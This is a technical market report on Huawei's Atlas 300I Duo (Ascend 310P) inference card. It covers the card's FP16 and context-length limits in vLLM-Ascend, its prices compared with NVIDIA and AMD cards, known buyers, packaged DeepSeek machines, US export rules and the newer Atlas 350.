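The only 16-bit floating-point format the 310P supports is FP16, but most developers publish their models in BF16, another 16-bit format. BF16 can represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸, while FP16 is more precise but stops at 65,504. The software can convert the weights to FP16 because they are nearly always small enough. However, a model trained in BF16 may produce numbers above that limit during its calculations, and in FP16 these become infinite and can ruin the output. vLLM's 2025 guide attributes the restriction to ATB, Huawei's library for this kind of model, some of whose operations can't handle BF16 on these cards. By 2026, vLLM described FP16 as the only format the devices support. Users have to select FP16 explicitly, and *Ascend Plugin* reports that models would not load otherwise.

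The card also can't use Triton, a programming language for writing many of the operations in new models. Developers therefore have to write separate versions of some operations for the 310P, which probably delays new models on the card. Qwen3.5-27B worked on Huawei's larger chips from release 0.17.0rc1 in March 2026, four months before it gained official support on the Duo. According to vLLM Ascend's *Atlas 300I DUO / Atlas 200I Pro*, users who install the plugin from source should uninstall Triton, because it may be installed automatically and cause errors.

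The hardware limits Qwen3-32B to two recorded graphs when it runs on several chips. Chips use numbered markers called events to signal that a step has finished, and each chip has a fixed supply. A recorded graph presumably holds on to its events, and a deeper model needs more of them. On Huawei's A3 servers, newer drivers allow about 32,000 events. The two-graph limit doesn't apply on a single chip, and the example for Qwen3-8B records six graphs, for batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The developers think they can fix the problem in software but have not given a date.

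With only two graphs, the user has to choose the two batch sizes that matter most. The example for Qwen3-32B on four chips records graphs for 16 and 32 requests, so the software pads even a single request to a batch of 16. The example for Qwen3.6-27B uses 1 and 8, which suits a small office better. Batches larger than the biggest recorded size would normally run without the benefit of a graph.

Some limits hardly affect a single user but make the card less suitable for a busy public service. A long prompt can interrupt other users' answers, because prefill and decode compete for the same chips. Large services avoid this by giving each stage its own servers, but vLLM-Ascend can't do that with the Duo. For Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, the plugin also can't run several copies of the model behind one server process, as it does on the larger servers. vLLM recommends predicting only one extra token at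 a time on the Duo, while its examples for the larger servers predict three.

### How long a context fits

A model's context is the prompt plus everything the model writes in response, and reasoning models need a long one because they write at length before answering. On the Duo, vLLM-Ascend's developers recommend a maximum context of about 16,384 tokens because of how the plugin builds the attention mask. Many models can handle much more.

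The mask is a table that records which tokens each token may use. It has one row and one column for every position in the context, and it blocks each token from using later ones. On the 310P, the plugin stores the whole table in FP16, at two bytes per entry:

**mask size in bytes = 2 × (maximum context length)²**

Doubling the context therefore makes the mask four times as large. The plugin sets aside memory for the mask based on the longest context the user allows, even if every request is short.

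| Maximum context | Size of mask | Share of one chip's 43.24 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 tokens | 0.5 GiB | 1% |
| 32,768 tokens | 2 GiB | 5% |
| 65,536 tokens | 8 GiB | 19% |
| 131,072 tokens | 32 GiB | 74% |
| 262,144 tokens | 128 GiB | 296% |

Adding chips doesn't solve this problem. Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the cache, but each chip still processes the full length of the text and needs the complete mask. For Qwen3-32B, the FP16 cache of a 131,072-token conversation also takes 32 GiB. Four chips would each hold 8 GiB of that cache and the full 32 GiB mask.

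This is a software problem. The mask's pattern is simple enough that a program doesn't need to store all of it, but the plugin has no compressed version for the 310P. If the user doesn't set a maximum context length, the plugin may default to the longest one the model allows and run out of memory.

The 96 GB card should have enough memory for more than the recommended 16,384 tokens. With Qwen3-32B in 8 bits on four chips, each chip would use less than half of its memory to hold about 8 GiB of weights, an 8 GiB mask for 65,536 tokens and 4 GiB of cache for one conversation of that length. The 48 GB card would have little or no memory to spare with the same settings.

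The guide to Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B seems to contradict this. It says four chips can handle contexts of 128K and 256K tokens, although its example commands for the Duo set the maximum to 16,384. With a full mask, 256K would be impossible on any number of these chips. Even 128K would leave only about 4 GiB per chip after the mask and the 8-bit weights, and the plugin might briefly need a second copy of the mask while converting it to the chip's native layout.

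These two models need a smaller cache for long texts because many of their layers replace ordinary attention with a method that keeps a fixed-size summary. But the remaining layers still use ordinary attention, and if even one of them needs the full mask, the mask is as large as it would be if every layer used ordinary attention.

The developers most likely changed the code between the two guides. The guide that warns about the mask still describes Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 support as a preview, so it is probably the older one. However, the July release notes don't mention a compressed mask for the 310P, and the newer guide has no long-context test results for the Duo. Anyone considering buying cards to run 128K-token contexts should first test that length on release 0.23.0 or later.

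## Prices, buyers and availability

Exporters in China sell the 96 GB Atlas 300I Duo for about $1,500 to $2,000, a very low price for that much memory. Prices inside China and evidence of who has bought the card are much harder to find.

### What sellers ask for it

Hardware Corner found the card on Alibaba for under $1,500 in August 2025 and gave a general range of $1,500 to $2,000 before shipping and import fees. In October, Red Hot Cyber reported a price of about $1,400 but wrote that the card was not on public sale. Both reports may be right if the Alibaba sellers are reselling cards that Huawei supplied to businesses.

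The best evidence for 2026 is Alibaba's *Radeon Instinct*, a page of accelerator listings from many sellers. Two sellers, in Beijing and Shenzhen, offer a new "Atlas 300I" with a fan for $1,750 to $1,900. That price is consistent with the 96 GB Duo, but the listings don't include the word "Duo" or the amount of memory, and Huawei has used the Atlas 300I name for several cards.

The page also gets other products wrong, labeling every item as having 192 GB of memory, even old NVIDIA cards listed for as little as $30. One seller offers an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, for $1,000, while another asks more than $4,000. These are asking prices, and some may only be bait.

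Nobody seems to have published a dated price for the 48 GB version, a winning bid for either version in a Chinese tender, or a typical resale price in China. Jishuzhan's title about "discarded" 310P hardware suggests a second-hand supply but gives no price.

### What the money buys

The price per gigabyte of memory shows how cheaply a card can hold a large model. The price per GB/s of bandwidth is a rough guide to the cost of decode speed. In the table below, the 2025 prices come from Hardware Corner and the 2026 prices from the Alibaba page. The Duo's bandwidth figure assumes that both chips share the work.

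| Date | Product | Asking price | Per GB of memory | Per GB/s of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Atlas 300I Duo, 96 GB | $1,500–2,000 | $16–21 | $3.70–4.90 |
| August 2025 | NVIDIA RTX 3090, 24 GB, used | $800 | $33 | $0.85 |
| August 2025 | Strix Halo mini PC, 128 GB | $1,700 | $13 | $6.60 |
| 2026 | "Atlas 300I", if it is the 96 GB Duo | $1,750–1,900 | $18–20 | $4.30–4.70 |
| 2026 | NVIDIA L4, 24 GB | $4,200 | $175 | $14 |
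| 2026 | NVIDIA RTX 5090, 32 GB | $4,000–4,250 | $125–133 | $2.20–2.40 |
| 2026 | NVIDIA A100, 80 GB | $7,000–10,000 | $88–125 | $3.50–5.00 |
| 2026 | AMD MI50, 32 GB | $300–500 | $9–16 | $0.30–0.50 |

The Duo compares most favorably with the L4, the NVIDIA inference card closest to it in purpose. The L4 costs about nine times as much per gigabyte of memory and about three times as much per GB/s of bandwidth.

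Used gaming cards are tougher competition. In August 2025, four used RTX 3090s cost $3,200, which was $1,200 to $1,700 more than a Duo, and offered the same 96 GB of memory with nine times the bandwidth. The four cards can draw 1,400 watts, also about nine times the Duo's maximum, so on paper they use nearly the same energy per token. The Duo fits in one slot and needs only 150 watts, which is an advantage in a small server or an office without much spare power.

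AMD's MI50 beats the Duo on both memory and bandwidth per dollar. Three MI50s together have 96 GB of memory and about 3,000 GB/s of bandwidth, and cost $900 to $1,500 in total. But the MI50 dates from 2018, each card uses up to 300 watts, and AMD no longer maintains its software. The Duo's price is unusual mainly among new cards that their makers still support.

These prices also help to assess Huawei's claim that the Duo was cost-effective for Pangu Pro MoE. At $1,500 to $2,000, a Duo is better value than an Atlas 800I A2 accelerator if the accelerator costs more than about $8,600 to $11,400, excluding servers. It plausibly does, since Huawei's newest accelerator reportedly costs about $16,000, but a second-hand 800I A2 might be cheaper.

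### The computer around the card

The Duo needs a host computer, which can easily cancel its price advantage for someone who wants only one card. A Strix Halo mini PC, a complete computer with an AMD processor that shares its memory with the graphics unit, costs $1,700. If the Duo costs $1,500, the host must cost less than $200 for the total to be lower, and if the Duo costs $2,000, the card alone is more expensive than the mini PC.

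The Duo may work in more machines than the ones Hardware Corner says it was built for, which are Huawei's Kunpeng servers and desktop motherboards with the Kunpeng 920 processor. Huawei Cloud's *AI-accelerated ECSs* lists machines for rent that combine up to six Ascend 310P chips with Intel Xeon processors. These apparently use the one-chip Atlas 300I Pro, not the Duo, but Huawei must still have drivers that run the 310P in Intel servers. The Duo may not work in an ordinary desktop, as Gamers Nexus found.

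The card works only under Linux, according to Hardware Corner. Linux is free, so the main software difficulty is the time it takes to find a driver, a CANN version and a serving program that work together. Cooling is a smaller problem, because the 2026 sellers advertise a fan for workstations and a suitable server already has strong enough airflow.

The server makes more sense with several cards. In March 2025, Zhejiang Cancer Hospital published *科研计算服务器集群技术要求* (2025) ("Technical requirements for a research computing server cluster"), which lists all the parts of a server with four 96 GB Duos. The server also has two 48-core Kunpeng processors, 256 GB of main memory, six solid-state drives and two power supplies. The list describes it as white-label, meaning that another company can sell it under its own brand. At export prices, the four cards would cost $6,000 to $8,000 and provide 384 GB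 of memory. The hospital gives no prices, so the cost of the rest of the server is unknown.

### Who uses it

Huawei doesn't seem to have published a shipment total for the Duo, and outside estimates are equally hard to find. Total Ascend chip sales can't be used instead because they include the much larger 910 series. The available evidence is buyers' requirements and sellers' catalogues, which show interest in the card but not how many are in use.

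The hospital wanted its Duo server to check whether medical records were plausible and accurate. Staff would need it only for the AI features, not to write or manage records. This work suits a card with plenty of memory and modest speed. For research, the hospital specified NVIDIA hardware: one server with eight A100s and another with eight A40, A30, L40 or L20 cards. The document was a market survey, which a hospital uses to collect offers before deciding what to buy, so it isn't evidence of a purchase.

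By December 2025, the hospital also wanted a server for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its *科研计算服务器集群项目采购需求* (2025) ("Purchase requirements for the research computing server cluster project") calls for at least 3,000 tokens a second with 256 requests at once, or about 12 per user. It also specifies BF16, which the 310P doesn't support. The server must report XID faults, NVIDIA's error codes, so the hospital probably had an NVIDIA machine in mind. It is unclear whether the hospital ever bought the Duo server.

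Another public buyer asked for almost the same Duo server, with four 96 GB cards and two Kunpeng processors, along with software for building chatbots and searching the buyer's own documents. It also required the ability to train and fine-tune models, which the Duo can't do. The buyer may have copied this requirement from the description of a software package that also runs on other hardware.

Cloud providers seem to prefer the single-chip version, the Atlas 300I Pro. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud business, offers the *PAK1型云主机* ("PAK1 cloud host") with one, two or four of these cards, each with 24 GB. It recommends these machines for search recommendations, content review and text recognition. Huawei Cloud's 310P machines also have 24 GB per chip. Single-chip cards are easier to rent out in small units, and most recognition models don't need 96 GB.

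Alibaba Cloud rents out groups of 64 accelerators for mixture-of-experts models with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud makes its M890 AI supernode available in China* (2026). Customers who only want access to a large model can use a service like this instead of buying cards. The Duo is more attractive to organisations that must keep their data on their own premises.

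### Packaged DeepSeek machines

Many Chinese organisations buy packaged machines that combine a server, accelerators, a model and the software to run it. A 2025 report by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, describes explosive growth in this market in 2024 and 2025 (*大模型一体机应用研究报告*, "Research report on the use of packaged large-model machines"). It attributes the demand partly to easier installation and partly to buyers' need to keep sensitive data under their own control.

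The Duo would suit the cheaper end of the market for DeepSeek all-in-one machines. Machines running the full DeepSeek model were selling poorly while buyers chose low- and mid-range ones, according to ChinAI's *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*, an English translation of a Chinese report. Smaller machines usually run the distilled models, and four Duos have enough memory for any of them.

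The best-documented packaged machines use larger Ascend chips than the Duo's. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed reports that Huawei's DeepSeek machines used the 910B and 910C. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, sells an inference machine with eight 64 GB 910B3 chips for the distilled 32B and 70B models in BF16, and a pair of these machines for the full R1. China Telecom chose the larger chip even for models that would fit on Duos. It may have wanted faster answers or more users per machine, and the 910B can run BF16 models without conversion.

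Other companies may well sell packaged machines with Duos, since the public buyer's requirements describe such a machine without naming it. There is no good public evidence that banks, telecom companies or hospitals use the card widely, but it could still be common there, because private companies rarely publish their purchases.

### Why Chinese buyers might choose it

Public money gives buyers a reason to prefer Chinese hardware. The buyer of the chatbot server required Chinese processors and a Chinese operating system. Researchers feel similar pressure. In *实验物理垃圾佬的高性能 GPU 集群* ("A physics scavenger's high-performance GPU cluster"), 武 (2025) cites a letter from a colleague who says that using Chinese technology makes it easier to win state research grants.

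The group also complains that NVIDIA cards had become a financial investment. In early November (the year isn't given), trading firms had driven the price of a used A100 to 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000. Even so, the group built its cluster around AMD's open ROCm software rather than Huawei's, partly because ROCm would make it easier to move to Chinese hardware later if necessary.

Many buyers still want NVIDIA hardware. Tsinghua University published requirements for a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, 1,700 GB/s of bandwidth and 24,000 CUDA cores. These closely match NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, which has the same memory capacity as the Duo and about four times the bandwidth. In 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance also still preferred NVIDIA and were waiting for news on H20 export licences, according to a Reuters report relayed in TweakTown's *Chinese companies prepared to pay $24,000 for NVIDIA's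 next-gen China-specific B30A*.

Smaller buyers can buy modified gaming cards instead. Chinese workshops replace the memory on NVIDIA's RTX 4080 SUPER to give it 32 GB, and TweakTown reports a price of about 9,200 yuan (roughly $1,300) each. Three would match the Duo's memory capacity for about $3,900 and have several times its bandwidth. They would have no NVIDIA warranty, which probably rules them out for a hospital but not for a hobbyist.

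American export rules affect the Duo less directly than they affect Huawei's larger chips. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips anywhere in the world could break its rules, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but not the 310P. It applies to chips above the performance limits in an export category called 3A090, which measures a chip by multiplying its speed in TOPS by the number of bits:

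**140 TOPS × 8 bits = 1,120**

The lowest limit in that category was 1,600 per chip, so the 310P appears to fall below it. Buyers outside China should still check the current rules before importing the card, because Huawei has been under separate American trade restrictions since 2019.

### The Atlas 350 and the Duo's position now

Huawei announced a much faster inference card, the Atlas 350, in March 2026. It has one Ascend 950PR chip and 112 GB of high-bandwidth memory, with a bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes a second according to Tom's Hardware. That is slightly more memory than the Duo has and about 3.4 times the bandwidth. For a dense 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the theoretical maximum speed for one user is 42 tokens a second, compared with 12 on the Duo.

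The Atlas 350 can also calculate with 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4). Storing that model's weights in 4 bits would raise the maximum to about 85 tokens a second, at some risk to accuracy. Huawei claims 2.87 times the H20's computing speed in FP4, but the H20 has no FP4 hardware, so the comparison isn't very informative. The new card's memory can also fetch data in blocks of 128 bytes instead of 512, which wastes less bandwidth when a program needs small pieces of data from many places.

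Tom's Hardware relays a price of 111,000 yuan, or about $16,000, for the Atlas 350, but warns that AI accelerators hardly have street prices. That is eight to eleven times the Duo's export price, and works out to about $143 per gigabyte of memory and $11 per GB/s of bandwidth. The same article puts the H20 at $15,000 to $25,000, or about $4 to $6 per GB/s, which is close to the Duo's figure. The Atlas 350 also draws up to 600 watts.

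A buyer could get eight Duos, with 768 GB of memory in total, for the price of one Atlas 350. The eight cards might serve many separate users well, with each card running its own copy of a small model, but they would be a poor way to speed up one user's answer because their 16 chips would have to send data to one another.

The Duo remains Huawei's cheap, low-power option, and the company doesn't seem to have announced an end to its sales. Huawei still has a product page for it and includes it in the MindIE-LLM support list. Open-source support has improved. For release 0.13.0 of its Ascend plugin, vLLM still called the Atlas 300I series experimental and advised users to start with the older 0.10.0rc1, but the releases of 2026 have made the Duo more useful than it was a year earlier.
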